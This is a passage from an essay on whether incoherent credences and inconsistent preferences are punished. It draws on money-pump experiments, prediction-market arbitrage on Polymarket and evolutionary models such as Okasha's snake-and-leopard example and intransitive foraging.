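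The other experimenters saw much larger effects. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants whose choices and prices conflicted carry out the losing trades. Reversals fell from 39 to 5 when they allowed at most two such trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades when they set no limit. Participants who had lost money on one pair of bets also avoided reversals on new pairs.

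In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the rate of preference reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds of arbitrage, and to below 5% after the ninth. They also asked participants about imaginary lotteries in which the prize was an experience, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants applied what they had learned to these lotteries too, even though no one could take money from them there. Participants stopped reversing mostly by lowering the price they put on the $ bet.

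In Cherry and Shogren's *Rationality Crossovers* (2007), preference reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. The effects were much the same when Cherry and Shogren only explained the money pump with hypothetical examples and nobody lost real money, which bears on whether an enforcer is needed.

So people who lose money to a trader in front of them usually learn quickly. But the experimenters set up the trader and, in Chu and Chu's case, forced people to trade, the same artificial condition that made forced betting work in theory. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that in ordinary life such an obvious money pump usually appears only in a confidence trick. People protect themselves from those with simple habits, such as ignoring strangers who make offers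 on the doorstep, which don't require consistent preferences.

The experiments also test whether preferences are consistent, not whether credences are coherent. The experimenter states the chances of winning, so a participant can believe what they are told, have coherent credences about the bets and still reverse their preferences. A lower price doesn't prove that a participant's preferences have changed. They may just have found a price that the trader can't exploit, much as a person with incoherent credences can post coherent betting quotients.

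### Reversals when nobody is exploiting them

Preference reversals can be very persistent when no trader exploits them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who first reported these reversals, found them among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

Loomes and colleagues tested whether ordinary market experience would remove preference reversals. They put 175 students into trading groups of five or seven, and each group bought and sold two bets in auctions. The $ bet offered a 19% chance of £18, and the P bet offered an 81% chance of £4. The groups repeated every auction six times and learned the market price after each round. At the end, every student chose between the two bets.

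The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with practice, but the reversals remained. In the first round, 59 of the 175 students set selling prices that contradicted their own choice between the bets, and in the sixth round 61 did. For buying prices, the numbers were 49 and 53. The familiar reversal, in which a student chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, fell from 49 of the 59 selling-price contradictions to 42 of the 61.

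In an earlier experiment, James Cox and David Grether found that reversals do decline over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that some of that decline came from people copying the market price. The auction rules put that price near the low end of what sellers asked, so anyone who moved towards it would have lowered their price for the $ bet in particular and looked more consistent without working anything out.

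Reversals may cost people very little when nobody exploits them, which would help explain why they survive. Braga reports that the economist Glenn Harrison calculated the loss in a typical experiment at about 0.6 cents per decision. The experimenters in these studies paid out on only one decision in 18, so the loss on each decision they paid out on would be around 12 cents, on bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85. Braga thinks the true loss could be several times larger, because Harrison could only count the part of the mispricing that contradicted the person's other answers. Even so, it is probably well below the $2 that the trader took from the woman with the lottery tickets.

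Inconsistent people may even do better than consistent ones. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, who gave 72 decision problems to more than 800 people. Those who broke the standard rules for choosing under risk and over time earned more on average than those who followed them, even after the experimenters controlled for income, success at school and attitudes to risk. But the experiment measured earnings on a single set of problems with no exploiter present, so it can't show how inconsistent people would do against an exploiter.

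### Bets that reveal incoherent credences

Nicolao Bonini, Katya Tentori and Daniel Osherson (2004) asked people to divide hypothetical money among bets and found that participants broke the conjunction rule, which forbids a higher credence in "A and B" than in A. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found something similar with real payments in 1983.

Tversky and Kahneman offered players $25 if a sequence they picked in advance came up anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. Most players picked the longer one, presumably because they expected a die with so many green faces to produce more green.

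Over 20 rolls, the shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8%. With a $25 prize, picking the longer one therefore costs a player about $1.10 on average.

The players bore this cost without anyone running a Dutch Book against them, but only because somebody had put the two options side by side with the same prize. The cost isn't a sure loss, since usually neither sequence appears and the player's choice then makes no difference. Neither group of experimenters went on to exploit the players repeatedly, so it remains unknown whether people would correct their credences as fast as Chu and Chu's participants corrected their prices.

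### Are coherent people more accurate?

Incoherence could also harm people whom nobody exploits, if incoherent people tended to be wrong about the world. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for a link between incoherence and inaccurate beliefs among men attending the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They recruited the men near the registration desk, offering $3 or a Swiss chocolate bar.

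The interviewer asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. He told each man that among men in their fifties having their first test, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. He then asked two questions. How likely is a man who tests positive to have cancer? And how likely is a man with cancer to test positive? By the definition of conditional probability, the answers are

P(cancer given positive) = P(cancer and positive) ÷ 0.05

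P(positive given cancer) = P(cancer and positive) ÷ 0.025.

Both fractions have the same numerator, so the first answer must be exactly half the second. The published estimates are 0.34 and 0.68, but a man who answered 0.1 and 0.2 would be just as consistent. The researchers measured accuracy with different questions, about an American man's lifetime risk of getting prostate cancer and of dying from it.

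Among the 125 men who answered every question, Arkes and colleagues found no sign that consistent people knew more. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is close to zero. The 24 men whose two answers were perfectly consistent were typically wrong about the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. The two least accurate men in the sample were among those 24.

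I would not put much weight on the consistent men doing worse, given how few of them there were.

The lack of any link between consistency and accuracy is harder to dismiss, but it is also limited evidence. A man who didn't believe the interviewer's figures, or didn't take them in, would count as inconsistent even if his own credences fitted together. And because the study measured consistency on one set of questions and accuracy on another, it can't show whether making a set of credences coherent would make those same credences more accurate.

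Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Guanchun Wang and colleagues (2011) took nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people, and adjusted them to be coherent. They could also give less weight to people whose estimates needed the most adjustment. The combined forecasts were more accurate than simple averages. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2022) asked novices, occasional players and experts to judge probabilities in poker. The more coherent groups were also more accurate, as were the more coherent individuals.

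Zhu and colleagues suggest that people judge a probability by bringing cases to mind, and that those who bring more to mind are both more coherent and more accurate. A poker player who knows all the true odds is also coherent, because those odds obey the probability axioms. In both cases coherence is a by-product, either of considering more cases or of knowing the odds. When players lose money at poker because they don't know the odds, most of it will come from incoherent players, but a coherent player who is equally wrong will lose just as much.

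### Arbitrage in a prediction market

Prediction markets come much closer to the bookie of the Dutch Book argument. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, users trade shares on questions such as whether a candidate will win an election. A YES share pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a NO share pays $1 if it is no, so each share is a unit bet. Everyone can see the prices, and traders can take either side. The platform holds a dollar for every pair of YES and NO shares, so the winner doesn't have to collect from the loser. If users dispute a result, holders of a separate digital token vote on it.

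Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They averaged the prices of completed trades over very short intervals and looked for moments when prices that should have added up to $1 came to clearly more or less. They left out moments when any share cost more than 95 cents, since by then traders were nearly sure of the result.

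On 7,051 of 17,218 questions, or 41%, the YES and NO prices failed this test at least once, and each time the total was too low. Many markets combine several questions, only one of which can have the answer yes, such as one question for each candidate in an election. In 662 of the 1,578 such markets, the YES prices failed to add up to $1 at some point.

These counts probably overstate how often a trader could have made money. When a share went untraded, the researchers carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours, then set it to zero. A low total could therefore include a price at which nobody was selling. They report a typical gap of around 60 cents on the dollar for single questions, which is hard to believe if those prices were really on offer.

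Traders' actual trades are better evidence. The researchers looked for users whose trades, made within about an hour, guaranteed a profit. Suppose the YES shares for three candidates cost 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25, a total of 1.10. The matching NO shares cost 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75, a total of 1.90. Only one candidate can win, so two of the three NO shares will pay out 1 each, and a trader who buys all three makes 0.10 whoever wins.

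| Source of the profit | What the traders did | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question | Bought both for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| YES and NO on one question | Sold both for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Several outcomes in one market | Bought YES shares | $11.1 million |
| Several outcomes in one market | Bought NO shares | $17.3 million |
| Several outcomes in one market | Sold YES or NO shares | $0.6 million |
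| Two logically related markets | Combined shares from both | $0.1 million |

Saguillo and colleagues put the total at about $39.6 million. Ten accounts made $8.2 million, roughly a fifth of it. The most successful account made just over $2 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 each. Some of the biggest accounts traded so often that software was probably running them.

Traders made hardly any of the money from related markets, such as one on who would win a state and another on the winning margin. To find these, the researchers had a language model compare more than 46,000 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election, then checked the promising ones by hand. Only 13 pairs met their definition, and traders had made about $95,000 from them. The researchers may have missed some pairs, and few people were trading when the prices in these markets failed to match. Still, the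 result fits the earlier point about computation, since exploiters made far more from prices they only had to add up than from logical relations they had to discover.

Some of the $39.6 million may not have come from incoherent prices. If a trader buys YES at $0.40 and then, half an hour later, buys NO at $0.45 because of new information, they have locked in a profit of $0.15. The YES and NO prices could have added up to exactly $1 at both moments. The method still counts the profit as arbitrage, although it came from a change in the odds.

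A more basic difficulty is that prices can be incoherent even when each person's credences are coherent. Suppose Priya has a credence of 0.40 that a bill will pass and sells YES shares at 0.45, while Tom has a credence of 0.60 and sells NO shares at 0.45. Both have coherent credences, and both expect to make money. A trader who buys one share from each pays 0.90 and collects 1 whether or not the bill passes. Priya and Tom lose 0.10 between them, but one of them makes a profit.

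This kind of arbitrage tends to correct the prices, because buying both shares pushes their combined price up towards $1. But it doesn't give Priya or Tom any reason to change their credences. Whoever loses will attribute the loss to being wrong about the bill, and may never find out that a third person was trading with them both.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

In Cherry and Shogren's experiment, the behavior of participants who only heard about the money pump suggests that people may become consistent without losing anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this more directly in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which of six standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly. The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had picked, Nielsen and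 Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them reconsider.

Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their online appendix that 60% of participants picked all six rules and only 3.6% picked none. They also offered six control rules to check that people weren't agreeing to anything that sounded like a principle. 64.5% of participants picked none of those. Many participants whose choices conflicted with rules they had picked then changed their choices.

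Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar method with 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary decisions about investing for retirement. After the students saw where their choices conflicted and had a chance to revise them, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the rules. However, in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people often kept breaking such rules even after reading arguments for them.

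The people who revised their choices had broken rules they had chosen for themselves, which gave them a reason to be consistent that didn't depend on a bookie. That is some evidence against the need for an enforcer, although participants may have revised because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. The evidence again concerns the consistency of preferences. Testing credences in the same way would require asking people whether they want their degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms, showing them where they don't, and seeing which numbers they change.

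## Would natural selection weed out incoherent agents?

If life is a series of bets, as Ramsey thought, an animal's bets affect how many offspring it leaves. On the evolutionary reading of the Dutch Book argument, creatures that act on incoherent credences tend to choose badly and so leave fewer offspring than coherent ones. If the young inherit their parents' way of choosing, incoherent creatures become rarer with each generation, until all the survivors behave coherently.

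Unlike a Dutch Book, this penalty involves no adversary who picks the choices that will hurt. The loss is also relative to rivals, since an animal that raises three young is doing well if its rivals raise two and badly if they raise four. And it is only an average loss, so an incoherent animal can be lucky and outbreed its coherent neighbours, whereas the victim of a Dutch Book loses in every possible case.

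Small average losses can still have large effects over many generations. Suppose two types start out equally common, and one leaves 1% fewer offspring per generation than the other. After 500 generations, the more successful type will outnumber the other by about 150 to 1.

### The snake and the leopard

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, asks how natural selection would shape an animal's response to information. His model has five parts:

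- *states* of nature, each of which occurs with a certain frequency
- *signals* that the animal may receive before it acts
- *actions* open to the animal
- *payoffs*, which give the number of offspring that each action brings in each state
- *policies*, each of which is a function from signals to actions, fixing what the animal does on receiving each signal.

In Okasha's example, an animal looks for food in an area with snakes and leopards. There is no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. The payoffs are as follows.

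| Action | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without any signal, the animal does best by staying put, with an expected 5 offspring compared to 3.83 for climbing and 3.67 for fleeing.

Now suppose it receives a signal, "safe" or "unsafe", before it acts. The signal is always right about whether there is a predator, but it doesn't distinguish snakes from leopards. With two signals and three actions there are nine possible policies, and Okasha compares three of them.

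An animal with the "Ignore" policy stays put whatever the signal. An animal with the cautious "Maximin" policy stays put after a safe signal. After an unsafe signal it flees, because fleeing has the best worst case, at least 1 offspring, while climbing or staying put could bring none.

An animal with the "Bayes" policy takes the action with the highest expected payoff given the signal. It stays put after a safe signal. An unsafe signal rules out the first state, and snakes are twice as common as leopards, so the probabilities become 2/3 for a snake and 1/3 for a leopard. The animal then climbs, because the expected payoff is 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 for climbing and 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.33 for fleeing.

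| Policy | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximin | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5.67 |
| Bayes | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6.33 |

The Bayes policy does best on average, even though an animal that follows it leaves no offspring when the predator is a leopard. Suppose each animal faces this choice once in its life and passes its policy on to its young. If cautious and Bayesian animals start equally common, after 50 generations there will be about 260 Bayesian animals for each cautious one.

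### Why no policy can do better

Okasha proves that the same holds for any finite set of states, signals and actions. Write p(θᵢ) for the frequency of state θᵢ, and p(Eⱼ | θᵢ) for how often signal Eⱼ occurs in that state. Vᵢ(u) is the number of offspring that action u brings in state θᵢ, and xⱼ is the action that policy x prescribes for signal Eⱼ. The expected payoff of the policy is

V(x) = Σᵢ p(θᵢ) Σⱼ p(Eⱼ | θᵢ) Vᵢ(xⱼ).

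The product p(θᵢ) p(Eⱼ | θᵢ) is the frequency with which the state and the signal occur together, and p(Eⱼ) p(θᵢ | Eⱼ) is another way of writing the same frequency. Substituting it and grouping the terms by signal gives

V(x) = Σⱼ p(Eⱼ) × [Σᵢ p(θᵢ | Eⱼ) Vᵢ(xⱼ)].

The part in square brackets is the expected payoff of the prescribed action given the signal. For the Bayes policy in the example, the sum is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2.67 = 6.33.

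Each signal has its own term in this sum, and a policy affects that term only through the action it prescribes for that signal. A policy that prescribes the best action for every signal therefore maximizes every term, and so maximizes the total. If a policy prescribes a worse action for some signal, both that term and the total are smaller than they could be, because every signal occurs some of the time. So a policy is optimal if and only if it maximizes conditional expected payoff for every signal.

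This holds even if the signals are unreliable. The result also goes further than an older theorem by Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that a Bayesian updater can't expect to do worse by using free information than by ignoring it. That theorem compares Bayes only with Ignore, not with policies such as Maximin.

### Is incoherence what gets punished?

In Okasha's proof, p stands for the true frequencies in the animal's environment. He suggests that an animal's behaviour could come to reflect these frequencies through past selection on its genes or, where conditions change too fast for that, through learning from experience.

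The proof also measures success by expected offspring. This is the right measure if the population is large and the risks strike individuals independently, but not if, for example, a harsh winter strikes the whole population at once. Okasha acknowledges that even where the Bayes policy is optimal, it won't necessarily evolve.

The assumption about frequencies matters most to whether natural selection could be the enforcer. The animals in the model have no credences, and true frequencies obey the probability axioms automatically, so the model includes no comparison between coherent and incoherent credences.

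Suppose an animal has credences and scores each action by multiplying each payoff by its credence in the corresponding state and adding the results. After an unsafe signal, a coherent animal with credences of 0.3 in a snake and 0.7 in a leopard scores climbing at 1.2 and fleeing at 1.7, so it flees and has 5.67 expected offspring. An incoherent animal with credences of 0.9 in a snake and 0.8 in a leopard scores climbing at 3.6 and fleeing at 2.5, so it climbs and has 6.33 expected offspring. Natural selection favours the incoherent animal here because the coherent one is wrong about how common snakes are.

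Some incoherence doesn't affect which action an animal chooses. Suppose an animal faces either a snake or a leopard, and the correct credences are 2/3 and 1/3, but the animal's are 1 and 0.5. Its credences violate the axioms because they add up to 1.5. But each is 1.5 times the correct figure, so the expected payoff of every action is also multiplied by 1.5. The ranking of actions stays the same, and the animal has no fewer offspring as a result.

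Incoherence starts to matter when an animal compares a payoff that it weights by a credence with a loss that it doesn't. The person who prepared for rain or dry weather in the earlier model did this. The shortfall was tiny, but it could matter over many generations if it affected the number of offspring. Selection would still act much more strongly against being wrong about the weather, which lowered a coherent person's payoff by far more.

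### Selection acts on behaviour

An animal can also follow the Bayes policy without having any credences. In the snake and leopard example, it only needs a reflex that makes it climb when it gets an unsafe signal and stay put otherwise. Unless calculating conditional probabilities itself helps or hinders reproduction, this animal will leave as many offspring as one that does the calculations, so natural selection can't favour either.

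According to Okasha, an animal will follow an optimal policy if its belief-like states match the true frequencies, its desires match the true payoffs, and it updates by conditionalization and then maximizes expected utility. This shows that Bayesian thinking is sufficient for optimal behaviour, but not that it is necessary. Okasha warns against confusing animals that have such states with animals that only behave as if they did, and he leaves open when evolution would produce each kind.

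Simple rules can do almost as well as Bayesian learning even in complicated environments. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) models an animal trying to survive about 100 days of winter. Food is plentiful in some periods and scarce in others, and looking for it exposes the animal to predators. One version of the animal applies Bayes's theorem to everything it has found so far to work out how likely it is that food is currently plentiful. Another version relies only on its energy reserves, which tend to fall when food is scarce.

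With the standard settings, the two strategies differed in survival by 0.04%, and by less than 1% under most other conditions. Bayesian learning had a strong advantage only when the food supply fluctuated severely and fairly often. A brain capable of it probably needs more resources to build and run, though Higginson and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure how much more. In most of the environments they modelled, even a small extra need would lead selection to favour animals that rely on their energy reserves.

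Experiments on real animals run into the same difficulty. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, reports that nine species of birds and mammals exploit patches of food as Bayesian models predict. He also describes tests in which an animal sees two containers holding different mixtures of food it likes and food it doesn't. An experimenter takes an item from each, keeping both hidden, and the animal chooses between the two items.

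Capuchin monkeys tended to choose the item from the container with the higher proportion of food they liked, even when the other container held more of that food in total. But they might have been avoiding the container with more of the food they disliked. In a further test with 200 disliked items in each container, their preference for the better mixture was only marginally significant. Even a clear success would have shown only that the monkeys respond to proportions, not that they have coherent credences.

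Many human credences, such as those about the remote past, may never affect how many children a person has. If they don't, natural selection cannot act on them.

### Brown and Maher on conditionalization

Philosophers had already used much the same mathematics to defend conditionalization without appealing to evolution. The standard reference is Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976). As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains, Brown considers someone who is about to learn which of several propositions is true and must decide beforehand how she will update her credences. After updating, she will choose the action that maximizes expected utility according to her new credences.

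The agent's present credences take the place of the true frequencies in Okasha's argument, and her utilities take the place of offspring. By those credences, she should expect to do at least as well by conditionalizing as by any other updating rule, and better in some decisions. Nobody has to punish her for updating in another way, because she expects to do worse by her own standards. However, the proof assumes that her present credences obey the probability axioms, so it shows how a coherent person can remain coherent as she learns, but not why an incoherent person should become coherent.

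Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, proves a more general version and offers it in place of a Dutch Book argument. David Lewis had argued that a bookie can exploit people who don't conditionalize by offering them one bet before they learn something and another afterwards. Maher replies that someone who foresees the second bet will turn down the first.

Maher's own result holds only when other things are equal. Suppose a woman can win $1 by guessing a coin toss correctly but will lose $2 if she is wrong. She thinks that Persi, who is about to toss the coin, has a 90% chance of being right about how it will land. She knows that if she talks to him, she will become certain of whatever he tells her. That would violate conditionalization, since her credence should rise only to 0.9. But talking to him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 to her, and if she doesn't, she won't bet. An animal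 could be in the same position if its only options were to trust an alarm call completely or ignore it.

Okasha regards the Brown and Maher result as a special case of his own. Brown and Maher assume that people choose by maximizing expected utility, and ask how they should update. Okasha allows any combination of an updating rule and a choosing rule, and shows that none does better than conditionalizing and maximizing expected payoff.

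Other combinations of credences and decision rules can do equally well, though. Suppose an animal gets the odds backwards after an unsafe signal, with credences of 1/3 in a snake and 2/3 in a leopard. It would flee if it maximized expected payoff, but suppose it instead always picks the action with the best possible outcome among the states it hasn't ruled out. It will then climb after an unsafe signal, because climbing could yield 4 offspring, and stay put after a safe one. The two mistakes cancel out, so this animal does exactly as well as the Bayesian one.

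### Cooper's stronger claim

William Cooper thinks the laws of reasoning are consequences of the laws of evolution. He therefore rejects the usual view, which we have assumed so far in asking whether natural selection enforces the probability axioms, that these rules exist independently of biology. In *The Biology of Logic* (2001), the opening chapter of his book *The Evolution of Reason*, he compares this view to Ptolemy's mistake of putting the earth at the centre of the heavens.

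Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, begins by comparing a population under selection to a person making a decision. His example is a population of animals that may or may not have shells. When a predator detects them, some dig and others run. If predators detect a proportion p of the shelled animals and catch a proportion x of the detected ones that dig, then 1 − px of the shelled diggers survive. A smuggler deciding whether to buy a speedboat can do the same calculation. If p is the chance that the coastguard will become suspicious and x is the chance that bluffing will then fail, a smuggler who buys the boat and bluffs will keep it with probability 1 − px. The smuggler should choose the most successful plan, just as the most successful kind of animal spreads through the population.

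Cooper turns this similarity into a theorem. According to *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, organisms whose strategies for choosing are evolutionarily stable, so that no rival strategy can displace them, satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's postulates, which are conditions on preferences such as transitivity. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a unique set of probabilities, and those probabilities obey the axioms. Cooper's result goes further than Okasha's because it gives the organism coherent probabilities of its own.

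But these probabilities only describe the organism's choices. In the formal appendix, Cooper explicitly interprets choice behaviourally, as what the organism does or would choose. Savage's method would assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to an animal with credences of 1 and 0.5, because it makes the same choices as an animal with credences of 2/3 and 1/3. The method would assign the same probabilities to an animal that made those choices by reflex. So the theorem can't show that any creature's actual credences are coherent.

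Miller objects mainly to a historical step in Cooper's derivation. Animals face so many different situations, and conditions change so often, that selection can't fix the best response to each one. Cooper therefore proposes that selection produced a general ability to size up a situation, estimate the probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected fitness. He admits that this would hardly seem possible if humans hadn't already done it. Miller replies that population biology doesn't imply that selection produced this ability, and that humans don't make decisions this way.

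Miller thinks that people guess which action will turn out best and correct their mistakes as they go. This isn't much help to an animal that has to choose between climbing and fleeing before it knows which predator is there. But Miller's objection doesn't depend on this account, because it is up to Cooper to provide evidence that the general ability evolved.

Cooper's view also provides uncertain support for the probability axioms. In *Radical Reductionism in Logic*, he concedes that some acceptable evolutionary models lead to nonclassical logics. He had already argued in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) that the fittest behaviour sometimes breaks the standard rules of decision theory. If the rules of rational choice come from evolution, the standard rules are wrong in those cases.

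Human behaviour poses a problem for Cooper and for anyone who sees natural selection as an effective enforcer. The players who picked the less likely sequence of dice rolls were products of natural selection. Okasha notes that people are notoriously bad at calculating conditional probabilities and often choose in ways that don't fit any set of probabilistic beliefs. Such mistakes may have reduced their ancestors' reproductive success too little to matter, or a better method may have required too many resources. Okasha also raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that some of the risks their ancestors faced affected everyone at once, so that Bayesian behaviour wasn't always the best policy.

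## When does selection favour incoherent agents?

Okasha's proof that no policy does better than the Bayesian one doesn't cover aggregate risks, which a whole population shares, such as a harsh winter. Okasha thinks real animals probably face a mixture of these and separate risks, as when one animal meets a snake and its neighbour doesn't.

### Good years and bad years

Suppose every animal breeds once and then dies. An animal of type X leaves 2 offspring in any year. An animal of type Y leaves 4 in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so Y has a higher average, 2.25, than X.

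If each animal had good and bad years of its own, Y would win. About half the animals in a large population of Y would be having a good year at any time, so the population would multiply by about 2.25 a year. But if a bad year is bad for everyone, Y's numbers multiply by 4 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones. Over one good year and one bad year, Y doubles while X quadruples. Long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly rates, and one bad year lowers a product much more than it lowers an average.

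A type that mixes the two does slightly better still. Suppose its genes give each offspring a 1/6 probability of being Y and a 5/6 probability of being X. Its population multiplies by 2.33 in a good year and 1.75 in a bad one, or by about 4.08 over the two. If it and X start with equal populations, it will be nearly three times as numerous as X after 50 good years and 50 bad ones.

Mixing is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. The expected value of a lottery between two options lies between their values, so an animal that cares only about its own number of offspring can never rate the lottery above both. Okasha credits Arthur Robson (1996) and John McNamara (1995) with independently showing that aggregate risk can favour animals whose choices don't maximize expected utility.

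This doesn't yet show that selection favours incoherent credences. According to Okasha, the best behaviour under aggregate risk maximizes expected payoff relative to a biased set of probabilities, which gives extra weight to the states in which the whole population does badly. In the example, the biased probabilities come from dividing each true probability by the mixed type's growth rate in that state, then rescaling so that they add up to 1. They are 3/7 for a good year and 4/7 for a bad one. At these values Y is worth 4 × 3/7 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 2, the same as X, so an animal can accept the mixture with credences that are wrong about the weather but obey the axioms.

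Okasha argues that aggregate risk can also favour non-Bayesian updating, though the best rule depends on the details. Suppose all the animals receive a forecast that raises the true chance of a good year to 0.6. The best type now makes 40% of its young Y, and the biased credences that fit this behaviour are still 3/7 for a good year and 4/7 for a bad one. An animal that conditionalized on the forecast would raise its credence in a good year from 3/7 to about 0.53, rate Y above X and make all its young Y. Over many years with that forecast, its type would grow by a factor of 1.74 a year, compared with 2 for a type that makes only X and 2.12 for the best mixture.

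### Counting shares instead of offspring

Alan Grafen and Philip Curry restored expected utility by replacing the number of offspring with relative output, an animal's offspring divided by the population average for that year. In a population of X, for example, an animal of type Y has a relative output of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 in a good year and 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 in a bad one, an average of 1.125.

| Rest of the population | Average score of X | Average score of Y |
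|---|---|---|
| All X | 1 | 1.125 |
| All Y | 2.25 | 1 |
| One sixth Y, the rest X | 1 | 1 |

When X is universal, producing a few Y is advantageous, and when Y is universal, producing X is advantageous. At the best mixture, neither has an advantage, so an animal that maximized its expected score using the true probabilities would have no reason to depart from the mixture.

Okasha doubts that organisms could do this because, as the table also shows, the score of an action depends on what the rest of the population is doing, which an animal can hardly know. He thinks an animal can at most use its own number of offspring as a stand-in for the score, though he accepts that evidence of animals responding differently to shared and separate risks would prove him wrong.

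Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, suggest a simpler way for evolution to deal with bad years. They open with the example of herders in northern Kenya, where goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for droughts. The herders still keep both, and switch heavily to camels once they can afford to. A household with a mixed herd, mostly camels, has a nearly 70% chance of lasting in the long term. A household with only goats has a 0.4% chance, because no number of good years makes up for losing everything once.

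Price and Jones argue that selection would lead animals and people to underweight good outcomes. In the theory they use, a person ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. A function w then replaces θ, the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, with a number w(θ) that is no higher. Each outcome's weight is the amount it adds to w(θ).

Suppose w turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.4, and someone thinks rain and no rain equally likely and values money in proportion to its amount. They will pay at most 0.40 for a unit bet on rain, because winning is the better outcome and gets a weight of 0.4. For the same reason, they will pay at most 0.40 for a unit bet on no rain. These prices add up to 0.80 rather than 1, so they can't both be coherent credences.

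Aggregate risk comes closest to favouring incoherence here, but it still doesn't favour it. The same person won't sell either bet for less than 0.60, since rain gets a weight of 0.6 when it is the bad outcome. A bookie can't exploit someone who buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60. The weight on rain also depends on whether rain would be good news, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the person believes it will rain. A cautious person can have these prices while keeping a credence of 0.5 throughout.

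### Foraging in circles

At first sight, selection seems to favour consistent preferences less than it favours coherence. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, model an animal trying to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy per period, can store up to 40, and starves if it runs out. It has to choose between patches of ground, each with its own chance of yielding two units of food and its own risk of a fatal predator attack.

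Arkes and colleagues report that the fittest choices among three patches are circular when the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38. It should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Above 38, the fittest choices are no longer circular.

An obvious response is that the animal's needs have changed between choices. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, imagines a man at a conference who takes the steak, then rejoins the queue and takes the salad. Nobody would call him irrational, since he has already eaten a steak. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* raises a similar worry about experiments, where animals have to learn about their options through repeated exposure, and that exposure can alter their state.

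But counting energy reserves as part of each option doesn't remove the intransitivity in the foraging model. The animal's preferences should still form a cycle even when its reserves are 20 for all three choices.

In a smaller example, an animal must eat at least once in the next two days or it will starve. It has the same two patches available on both days.

| Patch | Daily risk of a fatal attack | Chance of food if it escapes attack |
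|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 9% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 95% |

If the animal eats on the first day, it should spend the second on the safer of its two patches. If it doesn't, it should go wherever it has the best chance of both eating and staying alive. Suppose its patches are A and C, and it starts on A. It has a 40% chance of eating, and if it eats, it can stay on A in complete safety. Otherwise it moves to C, where its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Its overall chance of survival is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.855 = 91.3%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

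| Patches available | Survival if it starts on the first | Survival if it starts on the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| B and C | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| A and C | 91.3% | 89.3% |

So the animal should start on B rather than A, on C rather than B, and on A rather than C. It is equally hungry each time, but the patch it can fall back on differs. Starting on A is a good idea if C will be there tomorrow, but not if the only alternative is B. Houston and colleagues describe the same effect in their model, where an option that the animal doesn't choose now can insure it against a run of bad luck later.

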